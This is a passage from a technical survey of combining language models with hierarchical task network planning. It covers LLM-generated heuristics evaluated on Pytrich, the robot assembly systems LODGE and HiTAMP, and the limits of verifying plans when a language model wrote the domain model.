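| Robot | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Rover | 30 | 26 | 30 | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers | 20 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Lamps | 30 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
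| **Total** | **180** | **153** | **132** | **130** | **143** | **155** |

For the "fixed in advance" column, the researchers chose one language model and one search algorithm per domain, using only the smallest problem. The **virtual best** counts a problem as solved if any heuristic from the five main models solved it with any of the three algorithms. In Barman, that allowed up to 71 heuristics and 213 runs per problem. TDG, LMCo and PANDA were also scored on the best of three algorithms, but with only three runs per problem.

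The virtual best overstates performance because it picks the heuristic for each problem after the results are in. If one heuristic solves problems 1 to 5 and another solves 6 to 10, their virtual best is ten out of ten, but a user who has to pick one solves five. Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge that no deployed system can reach this score. The fixed configuration still uses some hindsight, because it counts the chosen model's best heuristic for each problem. A user could match it only by running all of that model's heuristics, which might mean dozens of runs.

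If the older methods get the same advantage, with the better of TDG and LMCo picked for each domain after seeing the table, they solve 147 problems, compared with 143 for the fixed configuration. The full results include four PANDA configurations, and picking the best of them for each domain gives 157 solved problems, two more than the virtual best of the generated heuristics.

Hindsight matters even more for search effort. The table shows how often the generated heuristics needed fewer expansions on problems that both sides solved. A ratio below 1 favours the generated heuristics.

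| Compared with | Virtual best: fewer expansions | Median ratio | Fixed in advance: fewer expansions | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDG | 107 of 132 | 0.74 | 54 of 132 | 1.00 |
| LMCo | 126 of 129 | 0.46 | 78 of 126 | 0.93 |

The advantage over TDG disappears when the choice is made first. The heuristics a language model writes also vary widely by chance. Two batches of twenty from the same prompt could differ by a factor of 2.7 in median expansions.

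The fixed configuration still solves more problems than either TDG or LMCo alone, which is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which of the two suits a domain. It solves ten fewer problems than PANDA, but nine of those are in Robot, and without that domain PANDA solved 133 problems and the fixed configuration 132. No heuristic in Pytrich solved more than 11 Robot problems in the main tests, so Pytrich itself is probably the obstacle there. Nobody has tried the generated heuristics inside PANDA, because it has no way to load them.

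In an earlier version with six domains, Meneguzzi and colleagues emphasised that the virtual best needed fewer expansions than PANDA on 83% of shared problems. The latest version puts this comparison in an appendix because the two planners count expansions differently, and the figure there is 64%.

### Where reading the state helps

The virtual best's advantage over TDG is largest in Barman, where the median ratio is 0.02, and absent in Rover. Meneguzzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the domains' methods. TDG ignores the state and always assumes the method with the lowest estimate. If transportPackage has a method with no subtasks for packages that have already arrived, TDG assumes that method for every package, so a delivery across the country gets the same estimate as a finished one.

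Barman, which involves mixing cocktails, has such an empty method for every task of achieving something. So do the tasks for stacking crates in Depots. The best Depots heuristic from Claude Opus 4.6 calculates each stacking task from the current state:

| Situation | Estimated actions |
|---|---|
| The crate is already in place | 0 |
| The crate is at the right site but on the wrong surface | 2 |
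| The crate is in a truck | 3 |
| The crate is at another site | 5 |
| Each crate that blocks the target or the crate to be moved | 4 more |

The heuristic assigns a value of 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 to a crate that is at another site and whose target has two crates on top, while TDG would count little more than the task itself. With this heuristic, the planner solved all 30 Depots problems.

In Rover, the methods already determine most of the cost, so a heuristic gains little from reading the state. In Towers, at most one method applies in any state, so the planner has no choice to make and no heuristic can help.

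More advice in the prompt improved the search in some domains. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers added notes about each domain's bottlenecks. With greedy search, the resulting heuristics needed fewer expansions on 77% of shared problems, but the number of problems solved stayed at 134 of 150. A worked example from another domain didn't improve the search, but it reduced the share of candidates that crashed from 17.5% to 7.5% by showing the model how to use Pytrich's interface.

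### What a bad heuristic can break

The planner's rules for expanding a partial plan don't depend on the heuristic h. A method must still apply, and an action's preconditions must still hold. Whatever h is, the planner can return only complete plans that these rules can produce, so every plan it returns is valid relative to the domain model. The heuristic affects which of these plans the planner finds and how long the search takes.

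The failed Depots heuristics show this. One from Gemini 2.5 Pro computed a cost for every method but then looked up the current method under a name that Pytrich doesn't use, so it returned zero for every partial plan and gave the planner no guidance. On each problem, 44 Depots heuristics from three language models all led to the same number of expansions, most of them because of this error. Each still solved 17 of the 30 problems. They had passed the selection test because the smallest problem is easy enough to solve without guidance. Testing candidates on more and larger problems, as Corrêa and colleagues did, would probably have exposed them.

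A bad heuristic can also stop the planner from finding any plan. Some planners discard any partial plan whose estimate is infinite. If the estimate is wrong, they may discard the only partial plan that leads to a solution. Pytrich instead keeps every partial plan in the queue.

But a partial plan can stay in the queue forever without being expanded. Each use of the recursive "get to" method from the HDDL paper adds another drive to the list and leaves another "get to" task at the front. Suppose a faulty heuristic returns 1/(1 + number of drives listed). The newest partial plan always has the lowest estimate, so greedy search keeps extending the list and never executes a drive. A* can do the same, because decompositions don't increase g. Checking for repeated partial plans wouldn't help, since each list is longer than the last.

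Even with a perfect heuristic, A* can fail to find an existing solution in total-order HTN planning, as Yousefi, Schmautz and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Good is Perfect?*. For instance, if a task can be replaced by two copies of itself or by nothing, A* can keep making copies without raising the estimated total cost. A* would be incomplete in more than half of the domains from the latest planning competition without a check for repeated partial plans, and might still be incomplete in roughly 40% with one, depending on the heuristic. Yousefi and colleagues describe a way to rewrite the domains that would prevent this, but they had not yet implemented it.

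In the Pytrich tests, every unsuccessful run either ended in a program error or reached the time or memory limit. An endless search would also reach one of these limits, so the results don't show whether any heuristic made the search endless.

### Compared with writing methods

When a language model writes methods, its mistakes change which plans the planner may return, but mistakes in a heuristic don't. A designer can therefore use a generated heuristic with a trusted method library and keep the library's restrictions. For example, if no method calls the bicycle courier, the planner can't include a courier in the plan, whatever the heuristic estimates.

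A heuristic can't supply missing knowledge. If the library has no method for planeTransport, the planner will fail even with the best possible guidance. Meneguzzi and colleagues started with complete competition libraries, so their approach doesn't reduce the work of writing one.

A heuristic also can't correct a faulty library, and a good one might make the fault more visible. Suppose truckTransport has two methods, one of which lacks the unloading step. For a delivery within one city with no stated goal, the planner accepts either method. A heuristic that accurately estimates the remaining actions steers the search toward the shorter plan, which leaves the package in the truck. The search is therefore likely to find such shortcuts when a generated library is combined with a generated heuristic.

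The guarantee also assumes that the heuristic only returns a number. In Pytrich, the heuristic is Python code with access to the planner's data, so it could change an action's preconditions while calculating an estimate. There is no report that any of the 928 candidates did this. Running the heuristic on a separate copy of the data would protect the original, and an independent plan verifier using the original files would catch any invalid plan.

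## What do these hybrids achieve on robots and in factories?

A planner can check a plan only against its domain model, but a robot can test the model itself by carrying out a step and seeing whether the predicted effects occur. LODGE, a system from Darmstadt and Bremen, uses the results to correct domain models that a language model wrote. In simulation, it learned to assemble a lamp in two of three runs but solved no more than a fifth of the tasks for a square table, a stool and a desk.

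### Which robot systems have a real hierarchy

Robotics researchers use the word "hierarchical" loosely. OceanPlan, an underwater-vehicle system that Puerta-Merino and colleagues cite, has "hierarchical planning" in its title. The phrase could mean either that a planner searches an explicit model of how large tasks break down or that one prompt writes an outline and the next fills in the details. A system counts as HTN planning if it has an explicit hierarchical model that a symbolic program searches or checks. Without such a model, only a simulator, the robot itself or another prompt can expose a bad decomposition.

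Systems that leave the planning to the language model fail this test. *LLM3* (2024) uses a language model to choose the actions and pass them to a motion planner, the program that works out how the arm has to move. If the motion planner finds no movement, the next prompt includes the failure. *LLM-Guided Task and Motion Planning using Knowledge-based Reasoning* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2024) improves the prompt with a structured store of facts about objects, but the language model still writes the plan. In *From Vague Instructions to Task Plans* (2025), a person's feedback corrects the plan.

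*LLM-as-BT-Planner* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, using a language model to write a behaviour tree, a control structure that groups a robot's actions into branches and determines which one runs next. The hierarchy is explicit, but the robot runs the tree as written, and a planner couldn't derive a different plan from it.

Some systems have a symbolic planner but no hierarchical model for it to search. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, had language models write flat PDDL domains for 30 kinds of drone mission. In *Bootstrapping Object-level Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model sketches what should happen to each object, and the sketch supplies subgoals for a conventional planner. The planner has to reach those subgoals but has no way to check whether they divide the task sensibly.

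Other systems have a real HTN but, as described, no language model. *E-UHTP* (Giacomuzzo, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) builds the network from annotated videos so that a robot can help a person assemble something without the two communicating. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (Chen and Deng, 2026) mentions a similar 2025 system by Angleraud and colleagues. The paper also describes a system that clearly has both, in which Kang and colleagues (2024) extended an HTN planner for assembly with a language model that translates ordinary instructions into procedures for handling things that go wrong. Chen and Deng's own system records which parts must be installed before others, but it has no task hierarchy.

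LODGE learns several levels of actions and tests them by acting, combining ideas from two earlier systems. In Ada, described in *Learning Grounded Action Abstractions from Language*, a language model proposed high-level actions for a hierarchical planner. PSALM, from *Language Models and Symbolic Planners can Infer Action Semantics through Environment Feedback*, inferred what actions do by executing plans and examining the results, but it had no hierarchy.

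### From "assemble the lamp" to a movement

**Task and motion planning** means choosing both what a robot does and how it moves while doing it. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) names two obstacles to its wider use, which are the heavy engineering work each domain requires and slow planning. Kienle, Alt and two colleagues tackled the first obstacle with HiTAMP, which is closely related to LODGE. They describe it by following a single assembly task from start to finish.

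The task comes from *FurnitureBench* (2023), a benchmark with eight pieces of furniture modelled on IKEA products. It exists as a set of 3D-printed parts for real robots and as a simulation. The lamp has a base, a bulb and a hood. As Kienle, Alt and colleagues (2025), in *HiTAMP*, describe it, the system gets from the instruction to a movement in four steps:

1. A language model writes a PDDL domain and problem with only a few high-level actions.
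2. The language model proposes a plan, and an automatic check returns errors until the plan fits the domain.
3. For each action, the language model looks for a matching **skill**, a ready-made routine such as closing the gripper. If the action needs several skills, the model writes a new, lower-level domain for it. The lower-level actions must produce the same change of state as the action they replace.
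4. The simulator runs each skill as soon as it has a place in the plan, and a program compares the expected effects with the observed ones.

In simplified form, the first plan for the lamp was:

```
grasp bulb
screw in bulb
    move above the base
    insert bulb into base      <- fails in the simulator
    screw bulb
grasp hood
put on hood
```

The bulb wasn't lined up with the socket, so it didn't go in. The symbolic check had accepted the plan, presumably because the language model hadn't listed alignment among the conditions for inserting the bulb.

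Once the program finds such a mismatch, HiTAMP must identify which earlier decision caused it. The fault could be in the insertion action, the decomposition of "screw in bulb" or the choice of skill. In a separate call, a language model is given the full history of prompts and answers, along with the simulator's result, and identifies the likely source. HiTAMP then replans from that point. Here it returned to the decomposition of "screw in bulb" and added a step to align the bulb with the base. The second attempt worked, and the high-level plan didn't change.

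HiTAMP therefore uses a program to find the mismatch and a language model to explain it. If the language model had attributed the failure to the grasp, HiTAMP would have rewritten a part that worked and then failed at the same insertion. The workshop paper covers only this task and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often the diagnosis is right.

Kienle and colleagues found that HiTAMP's lower-level prompts needed to include the history of the higher-level ones. Without it, planning became less stable and the system repeated decompositions. Ideally, each level of a hierarchy would work on a short, self-contained problem. HiTAMP's symbolic problems are short, but its prompts are not self-contained.

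### Keeping the levels consistent

In HiTAMP, the language model proposes the plans. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models through Environment Interaction* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of LODGE, in which a classical planner finds the plans, while the language model writes the domains, maps actions to skills and makes the corrections.

LODGE's high-level actions resemble annotated tasks, but LODGE has no methods. To break down "grasp bulb", it treats the change from "bulb on the table" to "bulb in the gripper" as a small planning problem and searches for lower-level actions that bring it about. This is close to the classical-planner alternative to ChatHTN, except that in LODGE the language model also writes the operators. Once LODGE has learned a lower-level domain for grasping the bulb, it can reuse that domain to grasp the hood without calling the language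 model again.

Splitting a task this way creates a problem that a flat model doesn't have. The lower-level plan may do more than the high-level action promised. Let eff(a) be the stated effects of the high-level action a, and eff(a₁…aₖ) the combined effects of the steps that replace it. LODGE looks for the surplus,

eff(a₁…aₖ) \ eff(a),

and divides it into two kinds:

| Surplus effect | Concerns | Example when the action is "grasp bulb" |
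|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | An object the action mentions | The bulb is also no longer upright |
| Side effect | Any other object | The robot has moved the hood out of the way |

If the high-level planner has no record that the hood has moved, it may plan the next step from the hood's old position. LODGE therefore prompts the language model to revise the high-level action so that its stated effects match what the steps do. ChatHTN's verifier tasks don't catch such side effects. But LODGE's comparison uses only the declared effects of the lower-level operators, so it can't reveal that the arm knocks the hood over unless an operator includes that possibility or a later simulator test exposes it.

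Before LODGE can compare predictions with observations, it must determine whether facts such as aligned(bulb, base) hold. For the furniture tasks, the researchers supplied only the predicate used in the goals, assembled, and LODGE generated the rest. Its top-level predicates included "aligned" and "holding", while those at lower levels described finer details, such as whether the gripper surrounds a part or touches it.

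For each new predicate, a language model writes a **classifier**, a short Python program that uses the objects' positions to calculate whether the predicate is true. The language model has to guess the program's tolerances, such as how many millimetres off-centre still counts as aligned. LODGE tests these guesses against labels that a vision-language model assigns from images of the scene, and scores the match with F₁. If the score is below 0.9, LODGE searches for better tolerances, staying as close as it can to the original guesses. If the score is below 0.6, it shows the language model the misclassified cases and has it rewrite the program.

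In the lamp domain, the corrected classifiers reached an F₁ of 1.00, compared with 0.84 for an earlier method that asks a vision-language model directly and 0.71 for one that relies on Python classifiers. The corrected classifiers are short programs tuned on a vision-language model's imperfect labels. They probably beat the direct method because a program with one or two tolerances can't reproduce scattered labelling mistakes, so the mistakes cancel out. However, if the model made the same mistake every time, the classifier would learn it.

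### How often the learned models work

Kienle and colleagues compared LODGE with two earlier methods for generating PDDL models, one by Guan and colleagues and one by Mahdavi and colleagues. All three used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025. The figures are averages over three runs. The last column shows how well LODGE's PDDL model matches a reference model, measured by taking random action sequences that one allows and testing whether the other allows them too.

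| Domain | Tasks solved, Guan | Tasks solved, Mahdavi | Tasks solved, LODGE | LODGE's model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 68% | 98% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Household | 0% | 3% | 44% | 0.69 |
| Lamp | 6% | 17% | 81% | 0.78 |
| Round table | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Square table | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0.53 |
| Stool and desk | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.52 |

The paper's text reports two successes in three runs on the lamp (67%) and doesn't explain the 81% in its table. Either way, LODGE did far better on the lamp than the other methods tested. Part of its lead over Guan and colleagues' method comes from the set-up, because that method normally relies on corrections from a person, which Kienle and colleagues left out.

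LODGE learned models for the lamp and the square table from scratch. It started from the lamp model for the round table, and from the square table model for the stool and desk. The lamp model was good and carried over well, but the poor square table model didn't, so an early mistake in a reusable library could harm later tasks. With so few pieces of furniture, though, the round table may simply be easier than the stool and desk.

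The table can't show how much of the success comes from the hierarchy, because LODGE also has a simulator to correct it. A 2025 round of tests with an earlier version of LODGE separates the two better. It used the same logistics and household domains, again with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Planner | Logistics, of 21 | Household, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, revising its plans after simulator feedback | 17 | 13 |
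| LODGE | 20 | 13 |

Most of the improvement came from the simulator. A language model without a domain model did nearly as well as LODGE when it could try a plan, see what went wrong and revise it up to 20 times. LODGE's advantage is that it can reuse what it learns. Carrying its domain model from one task to the next cut the input per successful task from 54,000 tokens to 31,000 in the logistics domain and from 130,000 to 113,000 in the household domain.

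In the same tests, LODGE with GPT-4.1 mini solved 20 logistics tasks when the language model proposed the plans and 15 when a classical planner did. The researchers attribute this to flaws in the domain model that a classical planner can exploit but a language model would ignore. For example, if the operator for loading a truck doesn't require the truck to be near the package, a classical planner will have the truck load a package in another city, because that plan is shorter. A language model will probably have the truck drive to the package first, as in a normal delivery. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, which struggled to propose plans at all, the classical planner did slightly better.

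An accurate heuristic carries the same risk when the library has a faulty method. In a simulator, exploiting a flaw can help, because the flaw causes a step to fail and LODGE can then correct it. The 2026 version of LODGE uses a classical planner and still solves every logistics task, which suggests its corrections now remove most such flaws in that domain.

### Out of reach, misread or dropped

The missing alignment step was a mistake in the domain model, so the insertion would have failed every time until someone corrected the model. An assembly can also fail because of geometry, perception or bad luck, and each cause needs a different response.

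| What goes wrong | What reveals it | Where replanning should start |
|---|---|---|
| The plan lacks an alignment step | An expected effect is missing | The decomposition of "screw in bulb" |
| The base is out of the arm's reach | The motion planner finds no movement | The base's position, or the choice of robot |
| The camera misses a part that is in place | A conflict with the design or another view | The state, before any change to the plan |
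| The bulb slips out of the gripper | An expected effect is missing | The grasp, from wherever the bulb now lies |

The first and last rows have the same symptom, so a program that only compares effects can't distinguish them.

Suppose the lamp's base stands at the far edge of the table. All the stated preconditions for inserting the bulb hold, but the arm can't reach the base. LLM3 would report this failure to its language model, which could choose different actions or different numbers, such as a new position for the base. LODGE would detect that the insertion had no effect, and could then invent a predicate for reach and add it to the preconditions. The planner would then need to move the base before inserting the bulb.

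Chen and Deng's system plans for several robots and people building a timber-frame wall. It assigns a part only to robots that can lift it, reach it and move it without hitting anything, taking account of where people are standing. If one robot can't reach a beam, the system assigns the job to another robot or a team. This avoids a failed attempt, but someone has to describe every robot's limits in advance.

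**A misread state.** The same system shows how perception errors enter a plan. Let I be the set of installed parts, U the set of parts still to be installed, and Pre(v) the parts that must be in place before part v. The parts that are ready for installation are

T = {v ∈ U : Pre(v) ⊆ I}.

If the camera misses a post, the post stays in U and everything that rests on it has to wait. If it reports a post that isn't there, the system may let a robot install a beam with nothing under it. A vision-language model therefore compares each image with the design drawing, and a set of rules checks the result for consistency.

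In their test on a wall with 27 parts, Chen and Deng report 97% accuracy for the state. If this is the share of parts classified correctly, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole state is right at a given moment is

0.97²⁷ ≈ 44%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the rules help. Under one rule, if the vision-language model detects a header, the beam above a door or window, it may infer that the supporting posts are there too, even if a worker is blocking the view. This is usually right, since a header needs support. But it could also hide the kind of event the system is meant to detect. If a worker removes a post that is hidden from the camera, no image contradicts the inference, and the system continues to count the post as installed.

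When the parts in U change in a way that no robot's action explains, the system concludes that a person has intervened. It then looks for the feasible plan that changes the fewest assignments. Suppose robot A is due to install studs 1 and 3, robot B is due to install stud 2, and a worker installs stud 2 by hand. Robot A can keep both remaining studs. A planner that started from scratch might have given one of them to robot B for no good reason, even though a person nearby expected robot A. Changing as few assignments as possible also limits the harm from a false alarm, because one misread part needn't disturb the plans for the others.

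LODGE tests the effects of every skill right after running it, so if a bulb slipped during the grasp, it would detect the failure before trying to insert the bulb. Its recovery module then looks for an operator to correct, because Kienle and colleagues assume that the same action always has the same result and that the whole state is visible. Under those assumptions, an unexpected result means that the planning model is wrong. But on a real robot, the grasping operator might be fine, and changing it after one unlucky attempt could make it worse.

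A sensible policy would be to retry a failed skill and suspect an error in the model only after several failures. If the bulb has rolled away, the robot needs a new decomposition for "grasp bulb" from the new position. If the bulb has broken, the robot needs another one, and the plan has to change at the top level. The hierarchy helps because the robot can check at each level whether the task is still possible. E-UHTP includes failure recovery and replanning during execution, but its tests were also simulated.

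Backtracking is also harder on hardware. HiTAMP's simulator can restore an earlier state, but a real robot has to continue from the half-finished assembly. LODGE's task decomposition suits this fairly well, because its planner can search for the remaining steps from any state that the model describes. A planner with fixed methods needs a method for a lamp with a bulb already halfway in, and someone who pictured only normal assembly probably didn't write one.

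### Simulators, laboratories and factories

LODGE's furniture results come from simulation, although the benchmark also has a physical version. A good simulated score doesn't guarantee a good physical one, and results can vary even between physical set-ups. When the *FurnitureBench* team rebuilt their robot set-up in new places, performance averaged 84% of the original. The robot's control program was sensitive to changes in background and camera position. LODGE's classifiers calculate facts from object positions, which a simulator can supply exactly. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from camera images, so an F₁ of 1.00 would be hard to maintain.

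Huang, Wu and colleagues also tested SPAR's drone plans in simulation. Ao and colleagues ran experiments both in simulation and on a real robot, and report that examples and further training improved the success rate. Chen and Deng's prompts refer to photographs of real lumber. None of these results comes from a working factory, and the two physical tests used systems without a hierarchical planning model, so they don't show how an HTN hybrid would perform on hardware.

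The wider literature on language models in manufacturing has a similar gap. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim reviewed academic and industrial studies in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (2026) and concluded that most approaches don't adequately handle real-time validation, human oversight, connections to the machinery or uncertainty. They propose a structure that covers all four, but as a guide for research rather than something a factory could install. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Vision-Language-Action Deployment in Industrial Assembly*, a preprint from August 2026, proposes adding symbolic reasoning to models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, for the familiar reasons that language models can produce physically impossible sequences and plan poorly over many steps. Symbolic reasoning isn't necessarily hierarchical, so the description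 doesn't establish that the framework would qualify as an HTN hybrid.

HTN planners without language models have already been used on production lines, according to Nau and colleagues' list of uses for SHOP2. A factory that makes one product for years can pay engineers to write the hierarchy by hand and test it thoroughly, so a language model would save it little. A hybrid makes more sense where products change every few weeks, because writing each new hierarchy then becomes the main expense. Those factories also have the least time to find out what the new hierarchy leaves out. A simulator could do much of that checking overnight if it represents the problems that occur on the line, such as worn grippers and parts that don't quite fit.

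## What does a symbolic check prove when a language model wrote the domain model?

A symbolic check compares a plan with a domain model. If a language model wrote that domain model, a passed check shows only that the plan agrees with the language model's description of the world, which may be wrong. In a 2024 test with PDDL, the best language model wrote valid code in 94% of its attempts, but only 25% produced a domain that matched the original on the plans tested. Parsers, planners and verifiers can't determine whether a domain describes the world correctly, because they use only the files they are given.

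### Seven claims about a plan

People who call a plan "verified" may mean any of several things:

| Claim | In the package delivery | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | The drive operator has a name and typed parameters | A parser |
| A plan exists | Some sequence of actions solves the problem | A planner, if it finds one |
| The plan can run | Each truck is where the next action requires it | A plan validator such as VAL |
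| The plan follows from the methods | transportPackage breaks down into exactly these steps | An HTN plan verifier |
| The stated effects hold | at(pck, dest) is true at the end | A verifier task |
| The model is what the user meant | "Deliver" means to the door, not to the depot | No program that uses only the files |
| The model matches the world | Trucks can't cross oceans | No program that uses only the files |

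A plan can satisfy one claim and fail another. For example, a plan to deliver the package by bicycle courier can run even though it doesn't follow from the methods. The plan "load, drive" follows from the faulty method truckTransportM but doesn't deliver the package.

A **faithful** model matches both what its user intended and how the world behaves. No single tool can establish both. The user's intention is not in the files, and the original request may omit what the user considered obvious. A reference model written by an expert helps, but Puerta-Merino and colleagues point out that even this is not conclusive, because a generated model can differ from the reference and still validly describe the same problem.

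Running the plan provides evidence about the world, but only about the steps that ran and the conditions at the time. It doesn't show what the user wanted. The user may also be wrong about the world. A dispatcher who believes a bridge is open will approve a model that sends trucks across it, even if the bridge closed last week.

### Checking a plan against the methods

In **HTN plan verification**, a program receives a planning problem and a sequence of actions, and decides whether the sequence solves the problem. Verification is quick for a classical problem because the program only has to run the actions in order and check the final state. An HTN verifier must also find a way to decompose the initial tasks into exactly this sequence.

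That search can be hard. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that verifying a plan is NP-complete, even when the sequence is already known to be executable. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, showed that it remains NP-complete with no compound tasks and only two kinds of action, neither of which has preconditions or effects. Several fixed sequences of steps that may overlap in time are enough to make it this hard.

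Suppose a warehouse has two such routines, "scan, move" and "scan, scan, move", and the plan is:

```
scan  move  scan  scan  move
```

If the verifier assigns the first scan to the longer routine, neither routine allows a move next, so the verifier has to go back and assign that scan to the shorter routine. The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of routines.

Total order removes this difficulty. Behnke and colleagues showed that verification then takes polynomial time, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. This follows from the correspondence with context-free grammars, which also makes it possible to repair methods by parsing. Real methods have preconditions, which grammar rules lack. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* (Lin, Behnke and colleagues, 2023) adds them to the Cocke-Younger-Kasami parsing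 algorithm. The verifier first runs the plan and records the state before each action. As it parses, it accepts a compound task for a stretch of the plan only if the method's preconditions hold in the state just before that stretch.

The verifier accepts the steps "load, drive, unload" as truckTransport only if sameCity(src, dest) holds before the load step, because the method truckTransportM requires it. If the method lacked that condition, the verifier would not check whether src and dest are in the same city.

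These results apply to grounded models, which have a separate copy of each method for every combination of objects. With 100 packages, 50 places and 10 trucks, the four variables of truckTransportM give 100 × 50 × 50 × 10 = 2.5 million copies. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) analyses models that keep their variables, as HDDL files do. Verification is then EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases need exponential time, and fixing the order of subtasks no longer helps. If every method has at least one subtask, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier but still hard. This condition held in 11 of the 24 total-order domains of the 2023 planning competition and 8 of the 11 partial-order ones.

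These worst cases are unlikely in a delivery domain. The proof uses a task whose parameters store the entire memory of a simulated computer, while truckTransport has three parameters. Verification is also much easier when the planner returns its decomposition with numbers that link each task to steps in the plan, as in the competition format, because the verifier then only has to confirm each replacement.

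An independent verifier protects users from bugs in the planner, and it lets them use plans that a language model wrote without a planner. In both cases, its answer is only as reliable as the operators and methods in the domain files.

### A truck drives overseas

Suppose that src and dest are in cities on different continents. A correct drive operator requires sameCity(x, y), because trucks in this domain move only within a city. A language model writes the domain and leaves the condition out, both in the operator and in the methods:

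```
operator drive(t, x, y)
  preconditions:  at(t, x)
  makes true:     at(t, y)
  makes false:    at(t, x)

method truckTransportM
  task:        truckTransport(p, s, d)
  conditions:  at(p, s), at(t, s)
  subtasks:    loadTruck(t, p, s), drive(t, s, d), unloadTruck(t, p, d)

method directDeliveryM
  task:        transportPackage(p, s, d)
  conditions:  at(p, s)
  subtasks:    truckTransport(p, s, d)
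```

The planner returns a plan in which truck1 collects the package, drives across the ocean and unloads. The plan passes every check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Parser | The files are well formed |
| Planner | Finds a plan with three actions |
| Validator | truck1 is at src before the drive and at dest after it, so every action can run |
| HTN verifier | transportPackage becomes truckTransport, which becomes the three actions |
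| Verifier task | at(pck, dest) holds |

The checks all depend on the same operator. After the drive, the validator calculates the new state from the operator's effects, which put the truck at dest. The unloading step and the test for at(pck, dest) both use this calculated state. The plan would still pass even if a person had written the intended effect, at(pck, dest), and it was exactly what the user wanted.

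A planner that looks for short plans will even prefer the overseas drive, because the correct route takes nine actions.

If the language model had left the condition out of the operator but included it in truckTransportM, the plans would be correct and nobody would notice the faulty operator. It would cause trouble only later, when someone added another method that uses drive and relied on the operator to reject impossible journeys.

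### When the language model also writes the intended effects

An annotated task helps because its effects are a second description of what the task should do, separate from the method. If the language model writes both, the verifier compares two of its own statements. Four outcomes are possible for a truck leg:

| Steps in the method | Intended effect | Verifier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
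| Load, drive, unload | Package is at d | Passes | Correct delivery |
| Load, drive | Package is at d | Fails | The check catches a faulty method |
| Load, drive, unload | Package is in a truck at d | Fails | The check rejects a good method |
| Load, drive | Package is in a truck at d | Passes | The package stays in the truck |

The check is still useful because it catches mistakes that affect only one of the two descriptions. But a failure doesn't show which description is wrong, and a pass can mean that the same misunderstanding produced both. A language model that reads "take the package to the address" as "get the truck to the address" could easily write the last row.

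The chance of missing a fault depends on how often the mistakes match. Let m be the share of methods that are faulty, and r the share of those whose intended effect contains a matching mistake. The check misses

m × r

of all methods. If 20% of methods are faulty and r is 5%, it misses 1%. If r is 80%, it misses 16%. A model that writes the effect straight after the method, in the same answer, probably has a high r, because each part of its output influences what it writes next.

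What a passed check shows therefore depends on who wrote which part:

| People wrote | The language model wrote | A passed check shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and effects | Methods | The plan does what people asked, in the world as people described it |
| Operators | Methods and effects | The plan can run in the world as people described it |
| Effects | Operators and methods | The plan does what people asked, in the world as the language model described it |
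| Nothing | Everything | The language model's statements are consistent with one another |

The overseas truck belongs in either of the bottom two rows.

### How many solvable models are correct?

Most of the evidence comes from PDDL, where researchers have reference domains to compare against. In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite actions from nine existing domains, one at a time, each from a short description. They put each new action into the original domain and tested whether the domain behaved the same way.

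They couldn't compare all possible plans, so they used a sample. For two problems per domain, a planner found the 100 cheapest plans in the original domain and the 100 cheapest in the changed one. A validator then tested each set of plans in the other domain. If every plan worked in both, the researchers counted the domains as "heuristically equivalent". These are the results for LLaMA-2-70b, the best of the seven models:

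| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 0.3% |
| Wrong types, names or numbers of arguments | 5.6% |
| Planner finds no plan | 43.6% |
| A new plan fails in the original domain | 12.0% |
| An original plan fails in the new domain | 13.6% |
| All tested plans work in both | 24.8% |

The planner found plans for about half of the attempts, but only half of the domains it could solve were equivalent to the original. For this model, a successful search was therefore poor evidence that the domain was equivalent. The 12% whose new plans failed in the original domain are the most worrying, because they allow things the original forbids, as in the overseas truck example.

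Finding such faults requires testing each domain's plans in the other domain. Removing a precondition never invalidates a plan, so the correct nine-action delivery plan still works with the faulty drive operator. The mistake shows up only when the validator tests the new three-action plan in the original domain.

Oswald and colleagues also tried counting differences between the conditions and effects of an original action a and its replacement a′:

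ARE(a, a′) = |pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|,

where △ collects the facts that appear in only one of the two sets. They found this a poor measure of quality. The faulty drive operator shows why, since it has a score of 1, almost a perfect match. A harmless redundant condition would score the same.

The equivalence test can also miss faults. If both sample problems took place within a single city, no plan would include an overseas drive, so the test would not catch a domain that wrongly allowed one. The test also replaced only one action at a time, while a fully generated domain needs every action to be right. On the other hand, the descriptions left out most conditions, so the models had to supply them. Adding some of the conditions to the prompt made little difference for the LLaMA models, but raised the result of StarCoder, a coding model, by around 10%.

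No exact test can determine in every case whether two hierarchical models are equivalent, so researchers will have to keep relying on samples. Total-order methods without preconditions behave like context-free grammars, and whether two such grammars produce the same strings is undecidable.

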